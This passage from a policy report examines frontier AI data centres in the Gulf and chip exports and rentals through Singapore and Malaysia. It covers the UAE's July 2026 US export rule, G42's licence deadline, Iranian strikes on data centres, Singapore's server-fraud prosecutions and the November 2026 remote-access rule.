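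Opposition is also growing elsewhere in Europe. The Irish Times' *‘All the benefit is for Big Tech’* (2026) counted almost 100 protests in 16 countries around the time of the Dublin march. But the European Commission wants to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and has proposed a law that would create zones with faster permits. Ireland, which holds the presidency of the EU Council until the end of 2026, is leading the member states' negotiations on it. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as competing for the projects that American companies may move abroad. As long as those governments can offer gigawatts of power quickly, a refusal in Dublin or Singapore will mostly send frontier developers to the Gulf.

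## Hosting the largest data centres in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies can supply electricity on a scale that Iceland, Ireland and Singapore cannot. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) estimates that one AI campus planned in the UAE will eventually need a quarter as much electricity as the country now uses. Running at its full five gigawatts, the campus would use 44 TWh a year, slightly more than the UAE's four nuclear reactors produce. The government can also add power quickly. Masdar, a state-owned renewable energy company, is building enough solar panels and batteries near Abu Dhabi to deliver one gigawatt around the clock, for about $6 billion.

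Land and permits are easy to obtain too. Residents have little chance of blocking a project that the ruling family supports, whereas opponents of a data centre near Ennis, in Ireland, kept it in the courts for two years. Before the Iran war of 2026, this advantage amounted to only about two months in the Carnegie model, but it could grow as American developers wait longer for grid connections. AGSI notes that imports met 71 per cent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and that the White House has since restricted foreign components for the grid.

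The Gulf states can also pay for the data centres, with far more capital than Iceland or Trinidad has. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, manages about $385 billion, and the emirate has a separate AI fund, MGX. Brookings counts this capital among the region's attractions because several frontier developers depend on private investors.

*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the Gulf states as "increasingly indispensable" to the expansion of AI. This seems too strong for a 100-megawatt site, given the UAE's small advantage in the Carnegie model. It is more plausible for a site of several gigawatts, which few countries could power within a few years.

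### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled the five-gigawatt campus in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother.

The first phase is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. It will cost $30 billion, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's data centres in the United States. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that the deal promised G42 far more computing power than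 the Biden administration's rules would have allowed.

Little of this is running yet. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to test them before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, writes that Khazna is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate.

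Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the one-gigawatt cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. It could also serve other countries, since nearly half the world's population lives within about 3,200 kilometres, close enough to receive written answers without much delay. The same chips could also train models, and the partners have not published how they will divide them between training and answering users.

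### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, has similar ambitions but fewer chips than it hoped for. It had spoken of 600,000 chips over three years, but in November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce let Humain and G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). That is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

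American companies have made large commitments in both countries. xAI announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia, Google announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Microsoft announced $15.2 billion of spending in the UAE. Latitude Media reported in spring 2026 that all of these projects were still under construction.

Some Saudis hope to do with computing what OPEC does with oil. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks describes a plan for a state-run exchange that would let Saudi Arabia shape long-term computing prices. The comparison with oil is weak. OPEC raises prices by holding back production, and the oil it leaves in the ground keeps most of its value. An idle chip loses value every month, and Saudi Arabia would have to buy its replacement from an American company.

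AGSI ranks Qatar third in the region, some way behind the top two. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company, Qai, in December 2025 and announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield, covering data centres in Qatar and abroad.

### The US rule of July 2026

The UAE's access to chips has depended on American permission since late 2023, when the Biden administration extended its export controls to the Gulf. ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw* says that flagship projects stopped or fell behind, while Chinese companies offered the Gulf states AI systems with few conditions. The Trump administration first approved chips for the UAE in October 2025, but only for American companies operating there. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the approval followed an Emirati promise to invest in the United States.

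A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, went much further. It first changed the UAE's place in the American country groups, which determine the controlled goods a country can receive without a separate licence for each sale. The Commerce Department took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern over chemical and biological weapons and over missiles, and put it into A:5, which includes South Korea, India and many European allies.

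Moving the UAE from country group D:4 to A:5 would have ended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips for nearly every buyer there, which was more than the government wanted. The department enforces that requirement only in certain country groups, including D:4, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and some other countries. The rule therefore names the UAE as still subject to the requirement and exempts a sale only if the recipient and all end users are on an approved list.

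| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | No, but Commerce intends to favour its applications | |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless Commerce approves them | |

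Anthropic is not on the list, although it could apply. The government agencies and the eight American companies, but not G42 and Core42, may also use a broader exception for other sensitive goods, such as thermal cameras to guard a data centre.

A company that wants to join the list asks the Commerce Department for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. For Emirati companies, the decision depends on American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant has complied with export rules, past and present.

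Just Security calls the result "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is roughly right for the quantity of chips, since the rule does not limit how many they may buy. But G42's approval is temporary, and some controls still apply to everyone. Exporters must refuse prohibited buyers and uses, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to keep checking every end user and to retain their records.

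Just Security also warns that Chinese companies could rent chips in the UAE, because the old licences, which restricted remote access, no longer apply to approved buyers. The worldwide remote access rule of November 2026 addresses much of that problem. Just Security's warning that a later administration could reverse the change still holds. Export rules are exempt from public notice and comment, so a reversal could be as quick as the July rule was.

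### G42's deadline

G42 and Core42 can buy chips without a licence for just under nine months. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department announces otherwise. If they have not become US companies by then, they must go through the ordinary approval process to stay on the list. The rule does not define what would make them US companies, so it is unclear whether a new holding company in Delaware would be enough or whether Americans would have to own most of the shares.

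Emirati officials have reportedly promised majority American ownership. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* cites a Bloomberg report from September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 said it was focused on long-term growth and did not comment on confidential discussions.

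The company has said more about the rule itself. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the UAE's new export status would strengthen AI security and disputed what he called "inaccurate" commentary (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

G42 had already made several concessions to get this far:

| Date | What G42 or the UAE conceded | What it received |
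|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | G42 removed Huawei equipment and gave Microsoft a board seat | $1.5 billion from Microsoft |
| May 2025 | The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in American data centres | A framework for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year |
| November 2025 | G42 accepted security and reporting conditions | Permission to buy up to 35,000 chips |
| February 2026 | G42 agreed to let US officials monitor who uses its clusters | Continued access |
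| July 2026 | Emirati officials reportedly promised that G42 would become American | Chips without a licence until April 2027 |

The table may make these look more like a series of trades than they were. The UAE's support for the United States in the Iran war also helped to win the July rule, which mentions that support. Still, G42 has changed its suppliers, its reporting and possibly its ownership to obtain chips, while the United States has never given it permanent permission to buy them.

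American ownership would also give the United States nationality jurisdiction over G42, which runs the data centres, while the UAE would keep territorial jurisdiction over the buildings. Congress could then pass a safety law that covered G42 as well as OpenAI.

### Conditions on security, none on safety

The July rule does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety framework or report an incident. An applicant's record of complying with export rules counts, but the rule does not mention its record of developing AI safely. Commerce has not committed to considering safety, though it probably could under its broad standard of "national security and foreign policy interests", since a model that helped people build biological weapons would threaten both.

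The earlier terms also covered security and investment. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it would monitor, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). The State Department promised the UAE continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 offered to match its infrastructure spending at home with spending in the United States, according to Bernama's *G42 Welcomes US Authorisation To Export Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2025).

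Protecting model weights serves both security and safety. A thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, so many developers' safety frameworks include defences against theft. If the conditions on the 2025 chips improved those defences, they also made the models somewhat safer. Just Security points out that the July rule dropped these conditions for new purchases and left American officials with less visibility and legal authority. The rule may therefore have weakened the one part of the arrangement that helped with safety.

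G42's monitoring system could also be useful for safety. Jacob Helberg, an American under-secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that it would let officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. A system that records who uses which chips, and for how long, could also reveal a very large training run. Finding the run is a necessary first step, but a safety regulator would also need to know what the developer was training and what precautions it had taken.

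*U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends formal governance and oversight for the Saudi and Emirati deals and a framework for applying the same principles to other deals. Its main concern is America's competitive advantage. The next chance to add a safety condition is G42's April deadline, when the company will badly want an approval that the Commerce Department can withhold.

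### What the host and the supplier can withhold

According to the Middle East Institute, Gulf governments also believe that supplying both energy and large-scale computing could bring them "new geo-economic leverage". The obsolescing bargain supports this belief as long as a site's chips remain useful.

Once Stargate UAE is running at one gigawatt, the Emirati government could cut the site's electricity, block its data cables, refuse visas to its engineers or stop its chips from leaving the country. A power cut would cost nearly $2 billion a month in lost revenue, as it would at a site of the same size in Iceland. OpenAI could move some of its work to other data centres, but most of those would already be busy.

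The textbook bargain assumes that foreigners have paid for the assets that cannot be moved. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, so a large part of the risk falls on the host. If the American companies left, G42 would own empty halls with a gigawatt of power. Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment account for $6 billion to $9 billion of the $30 billion first phase, based on the Carnegie model's cost shares.

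Replacing the chips in the data halls would require American permission. If 35,000 chips use 100 megawatts, it is easy to estimate how many a campus needs and how many its operator must replace each year.

| Capacity | Chips to fill it | Replacements a year, three-year life | Replacements a year, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 megawatts | 70,000 | 23,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 gigawatt | 350,000 | 117,000 | 58,000 |
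| 5 gigawatts | 1,750,000 | 583,000 | 292,000 |

Newer chips each draw more power, so the actual number of chips would probably be lower. But the full campus could still need most of the 500,000 chips a year in the 2025 framework just to maintain its capacity. If chips lasted only three years, even 500,000 a year would not be enough.

A data centre that stops receiving new chips falls behind before its old ones fail. Epoch AI has estimated that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, after three years a rival with the latest chips could get about 2.7 times as much computing from each gigawatt. The old site could still run models for customers, but it would be a poor place to train a frontier model.

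The UAE would therefore have the advantage in a dispute lasting weeks, and the United States in one lasting years. Requiring licences to be renewed strengthens the American side further. G42's approval expires in less than half the time it takes to build a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, so the company must commit money to buildings before it knows whether it can equip them. The American companies on the list have no such deadline, which gives the UAE a reason to fill the campus with their chips instead of G42's.

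American companies are to operate the cluster, so the United States could also act before the chips wear out by ordering those companies to stop, as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. Such an order would hurt OpenAI as well as the UAE, so the threat is more credible in a serious crisis than in an ordinary disagreement.

None of this gives the UAE much reason to use its leverage for safety. It would be demanding that developers spend more on precautions while it was trying to attract them. It would also need continued chip approvals from a government that had not asked for this.

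### Gulf money in the developers

Gulf funds own parts of several frontier developers. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, MGX gained about $20 billion, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*.

OpenAI turned to the same investors that autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*, reported in October that it was seeking $30 billion from Emirati funds and the American asset manager BlackRock, at a valuation OpenAI had set itself. A month later, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* reported that OpenAI now wanted up to $20 billion and valued itself at $1.25 trillion, down from as much as $1.5 trillion. An Emirati group that included MGX expected to be the largest investor, committing several billion dollars.

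At that valuation, the entire $20 billion would buy about 1.6 per cent of OpenAI, too little to outvote the other shareholders. Some Gulf stakes have carried no votes, such as the Anthropic shares that a Mubadala company bought from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2024.

An investor can still have influence if the company expects to need more of its money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025. He wanted Gulf investment because staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. But he opposed building large training clusters in the region and worried that the prospect of further investment would give the investors some soft power over that decision. His answer was to accept purely financial investment and refuse any conditions about data centres.

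The memo shows that the head of a frontier developer thought such pressure likely enough to plan for, but not that the pressure worked. The influence he feared was also about where the company would build, which matters more to a Gulf government than how the company tests its models. Anthropic's absence from the July list fits the policy he described, but the company may have had other reasons. Its stock market listing should weaken any influence the funds have over it, because it can now sell shares to the public.

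OpenAI is a less clear case. It has accepted Emirati money and is the main tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus. The investment might have encouraged it to build there, but so might the power supply and the $30 billion cluster that others were building. MGX has backed several competing developers, so it looks more like an investor spreading its risks than an owner trying to direct one company.

Critics have made more specific allegations about Emirati influence over the US government. Four days before President Trump's inauguration, investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into his family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, for almost half of the shares. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* lists at least ten later policy actions that benefited the UAE. Helberg denied that the money had bought access to chips, telling Congress that the United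 States wanted to export them anyway. The report comes from the president's political opponents, and the order of events does not prove that the UAE got favourable policies in exchange for the investment. If the investment did help, it bought the UAE more than a small stake in an AI developer could, because the Commerce Department decides who gets the chips.

### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli air strikes that had begun the war in February. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site had supported American military and intelligence work. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July after a ceasefire collapsed, and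 the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of the site. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times confirmed through two sources that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The UAE has since reconsidered its plan to build the campus on a single site of 26 square kilometres. According to people familiar with the discussions, the first gigawatt will go ahead there with better protection against air attack, but the other four gigawatts will probably be spread across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, missile interceptors and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned and it keeps the details under review.

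Splitting the campus across several sites would make it less useful for the largest training runs, because the sites would need expensive fibre links with enormous capacity between them. Inference would suffer much less, because any site with an idle copy of the model can handle a request.

Insurance and delay could cost more than the Gulf's cheap power saves. Just Security assumes a six-month delay, construction costs 10 per cent higher (excluding the computers), and war insurance at 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, the return on a data centre in the UAE is likely to fall below that on one in the United States. For the $30 billion first phase, the insurance alone would cost $150 million a year, more than half of what a developer would save if power were three cents cheaper per kilowatt-hour.

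So far the war seems to have changed plans more than it has stopped construction. Khazna finished the first two buildings about 19 months after the unveiling, close to the 22 months a smaller Emirati data centre typically took before the war, though it still had to commission them. The companies had committed to this phase before the first strike, so their choices about the remaining four gigawatts will be better evidence of how much the attacks deter them. Some Emirati money is also going elsewhere, with MGX increasing its investment in a data-centre project near Paris with the French developer Mistral.

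### What the risks imply for frontier AI

The case for hosting in the Gulf is strongest if American sites are running out. Emirati power and money would let developers expand sooner, and a UAE that depends on American chips has less reason to buy Chinese ones. ECFR reports that Chinese companies moved in after 2023 when the United States held back, which supports this argument. Brookings accepts that some foreign hosting is useful but raises several objections to placing frontier AI there.

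Jurisdiction is one risk of hosting data centres in the Gulf. A host government may have legal powers to demand data or change how a site operates, even if it is friendly to the United States. Spies or corrupt employees could also steal a model's weights. Theft is possible even at a site that only runs finished models, because it needs the weights on its machines to answer users. Gulf governments have proposed data-embassy laws to reassure foreign customers, but such laws cannot prevent an employee from copying the weights.

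Brookings is concerned more about future dependence. The first 200 megawatts would hold around 70,000 GB300 chips, each about two and a half times as powerful as an H100. Together, they would provide roughly 1 per cent of the world capacity Stanford HAI counted in 2026. The United States could lose this much without serious harm, although OpenAI might be affected. Brookings compares the longer-term danger to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, and warns that concentrated computing abroad could lead the United States to promise to defend it.

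For a Gulf government, such a promise could be one of the benefits of hosting. Just Security mentions speculation that the Gulf states invested in American AI partly to secure American protection. If so, the results have been poor, because the American connection helped to make the data centres targets. No agreement with the host can remove the risk of attack, and Brookings says that air defences and reinforced buildings are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

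A strike on a data centre would destroy chips and interrupt the work running on them, but it need not destroy a model, since the developer can keep copies of the weights in other countries. The interruption might be tolerable for a service that can switch to another site, but it could delay a large training run by months if no other cluster were free.

Brookings therefore suggests deciding which kinds of work each country may host, and under what conditions, instead of accepting or rejecting foreign sites as a whole. Running older or less capable models for users in the region would expose little of strategic value. Training a frontier model, or using one for AI research, would put the most valuable weights and the largest clusters within range of Iranian drones. The July rule doesn't distinguish between these uses, so an approved American company may use its chips in Abu Dhabi for either.

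## Chips shipped through and rented from Singapore and its region

The UAE obtains American chips through a list of approved buyers, but Southeast Asia had no such list. Until November 2026, buyers in Singapore and Malaysia that were not Chinese-owned generally needed no American licence for AI chips, and Chinese companies could rent chips there that they would have needed a licence to buy. Much of this trade was legal, but prosecutors in Singapore allege that some of it involved fraud, and American officials suspect that some chips went on to China.

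### What Nvidia's Singapore figures count

Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025, but only about 1 per cent of the chips were in use there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Most of the gap arises because Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing address, and many international companies have their invoices sent to an office in Singapore and their chips shipped elsewhere. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in August 2025 that American customers accounted for more than 99 per cent of the data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore that quarter.

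| What the figure counts | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|
| Billed to Singapore, year to January 2025 (Nvidia's annual report) | 18% |
| Billed to Singapore, 2025 | 22% |
| Shipped to Singapore, year to January 2025 (Nvidia's annual report) | under 2% |
| Physically delivered to Singapore (trade minister, February 2025) | under 1% |
| Sent on or rented to users under US restrictions | no figure |

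The gap between 22 per cent and 1 per cent therefore does not measure smuggling. But the small share delivered to Singapore does not rule smuggling out, because Nvidia's figures cover only its own sales. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If one of them assembles a server in another country and a trader then ships it through Singapore to Malaysia, Nvidia's figures may not include a delivery to Singapore. The criminal cases in Singapore involve servers, not chips bought directly from Nvidia.

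Estimates of how many chips reach restricted users are very rough. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. Their estimate covers every route, and nobody has published a reliable figure for Singapore's share.

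### The prosecutions in Singapore

Singapore's police began investigating in 2025 after an anonymous tip-off that companies were exporting servers with Nvidia chips to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. Prosecutors charged three men in February of that year. They added charges in July 2026, when the case grew to four people and four companies (Hsiao, 2026, *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*).

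On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, a company director, with 41 money-laundering offences, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), two firms he helped to run allegedly acquired 917 servers from another of the accused companies, Aperia International. If each server held eight chips, the usual number in an AI server, they contained about 7,300 chips. The allegations have not been proven in court.

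The charges are for fraud and money laundering because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But American rules give suppliers a reason to ask where a server is going, and a buyer who lies in reply may be committing fraud under Singaporean law, which carries a prison sentence of up to 20 years. Singapore can therefore punish some breaches of American controls without adopting them, but prosecutors have to prove deception, which is harder than proving that a chip left the country.

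### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with subsidiaries elsewhere in the region, was a partner of Nvidia. The US government began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

Singapore began its own investigation of Megaspeed in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), it learned of the American interest only on 24 June, when US officials inspected Megaspeed with the company's agreement. Police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, that day and impounded her passport.

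Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2025 by billing location, but less than 2% by shipment destination. Many customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing while their chips are shipped elsewhere, so the billing figure is not a measure of diversion to China. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about the equipment's end users. The government said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and had been sent on from Singapore to Malaysia, and that it did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

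| Claim | Where it stood in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies under investigation sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia | Singapore's government states this as fact |
| The servers then left Malaysia for somewhere else | Police are investigating; Malaysia's prime minister said he had seen no sign that Megaspeed had moved chips out |
| Alice Huang committed offences over false declarations | Singapore's police found insufficient evidence in February 2026 |
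| She knowingly gave the police inaccurate information | The police concluded that she did, warned her and barred her from returning; no court has ruled on it |
| Megaspeed's Malaysian arm ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba | The New York Times reported this |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | American officials suspect it; investigations of the company continue |

Even if the report about Alibaba is right, it would not by itself prove smuggling, since the chips could have stayed in Johor.

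On 23 November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List. Anyone sending them goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Another, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian company that the US listed under Malaysia. Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government replied that it had no record of the company operating there.

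### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

A smuggled chip crosses a border and stays with its new owner, whereas a rented chip never leaves its data centre.

American export controls mainly covered the movement of goods, software and technical information. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that the controls did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The United States kept that position when it first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company the same chips that an exporter would need a licence to ship to China.

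In May 2025 BIS warned suppliers that they might need a licence if they knew a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Nvidia also required its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services. People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

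This suggests renting may have given Chinese companies at least as much computing as the smuggling in the Singapore cases. If only a tenth of that half, or 70 megawatts, held Nvidia's GB300 chips at the density of the first phase in Abu Dhabi, there would be about 24,500 of them, more than three times as many chips as the 917 servers would have held. Each would also be much more powerful than the chips of a few years earlier. The true share is unknown, because Malaysian data centres do not have to name their users and much of their capacity runs ordinary cloud services.

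Renting is also easier to stop. The operator has billing records, can see how much capacity a customer uses, and can disconnect the customer within minutes. Disconnection prevents the customer's next large training run, but the customer can keep using a model it has already trained on other machines if it has downloaded the weights.

### From the May guidance to the November rule

In November 2023 the United States extended its chip controls to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore then needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even if it promised to keep them there. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration moved part of this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the new rule, and exporters began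 asking whether the older requirement still applied.

A year later, BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, that the licence requirement still applied to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using and servicing chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS did not define the term. The guidance did nothing about Chinese companies that rented chips from a foreign owner.

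| Period | A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore buys chips | A Chinese company rents them in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 2023 | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| November 2023 to May 2025 | Licence | Usually no licence |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence, though exporters were unsure | Usually no licence |
| 31 May to 18 November 2026 | Licence, now confirmed | Usually no licence |
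| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence | Chip supplier needs a licence if the rental exceeds 12 million TPP |

The rule announced on 16 November 2026 covers renting as well. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect when it was published three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, so companies must already comply while the government takes public comments until 19 January 2027.

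The rule still controls the chips, not the rental contract. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Linked data centres count as one if they work as a single system. The requirement also applies if chips already abroad change hands or switch to such a use. 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that it covers computing that a Chinese company obtains through a third party. Systems that recommend products in online shops or posts on social media are exempt under certain conditions.

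Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions".

The United States now separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of these countries, whoever will use them. It considers these countries more likely than others to be used for diversion. Buyers and users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions monthly. Chips invoiced to Singapore but delivered to Texas do not need this licence, so most of the sales Nvidia records under Singapore should be unaffected.

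The companies may still challenge parts of the rule. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "significant but contestable". The government told the industry in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing was outside the export rules, so it would find it hard to treat all such rentals as violations.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest product of speed and bit length. The table uses the manufacturers' published speeds and excludes the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

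| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Bit length | TPP | Chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 8 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Nvidia B300, as used in GB300 systems | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 | 200 |

These figures agree with a separate January 2026 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the H200 and MI325X as examples of chips below 21,000 TPP. The rule also let officials review licence applications to sell such chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal.

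Two hundred B300s fill fewer than three of Nvidia's standard 72-chip racks. At the Abu Dhabi campus's ratio of chips to power, they would need about 0.6 megawatts, compared with 1,000 megawatts for the campus's first phase. A company reaches the limit with about a quarter as many B300s as H100s, although a B300 is only about two and a half times as fast at the 8-bit and 16-bit operations common in training. The B300's 4-bit speed, which is mainly useful for running finished models, accounts for the difference.

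The limit is also low compared with what safety laws cover. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second each, 758 H100s would together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take more than ten years to reach California's threshold. The export rule therefore affects many Chinese companies that are nowhere near training a frontier model, which makes it a blunt way to limit frontier training. But a higher limit would allow a Chinese developer to do a lot of useful research on rented chips.

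### What Singapore and Malaysia did, and when

| Date | What the government did | American pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore investigated server sales and charged three men | US lawmakers had singled out Singapore in January, but no government had asked for an investigation |
| July 2025 | Malaysia required permits for American AI chips leaving the country | US officials had asked for closer monitoring, and Bloomberg had just reported a draft US rule restricting sales to Malaysia |
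| 12–13 November 2026 | Malaysia considered a law to monitor data centres and checked whether imported chips had left | Malaysia expected new American controls within days |
| 17 November 2026 | Singapore offered to facilitate American checks on chip users | The US had announced its rule the day before |
| 18 November 2026 | Malaysia's trade minister said data centres should comply | The same rule |
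| 24 November 2026 | Malaysia said it would advise data centres to shut out seven companies | The US had blacklisted them the day before |

Singapore has the better claim to have acted on its own. Its government says the police began investigating without a request from any other country and without knowing that the United States was already looking into Megaspeed. But American politicians had been publicly complaining about Singapore since the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that shook stock markets in January 2025, so the government had a strong reason to protect its reputation even without a formal request.

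Malaysia has mostly reacted to events. It still does not require a licence to import AI chips, and in mid-November it was only considering the proposed monitoring law described in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 10 November the trade minister said there was no investigation of Megaspeed's Malaysian arm because there was no "credible evidence" or foreign request. Three days later his ministry stressed that it had not cleared the company. By 18 November the minister was telling data centre operators to follow the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

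Singapore used criminal law against particular companies, while Malaysia advised data centres about the blacklist. That advice has less legal force, but an operator that wants more American chips has good reason to follow it.

### The case that these hubs weaken the controls

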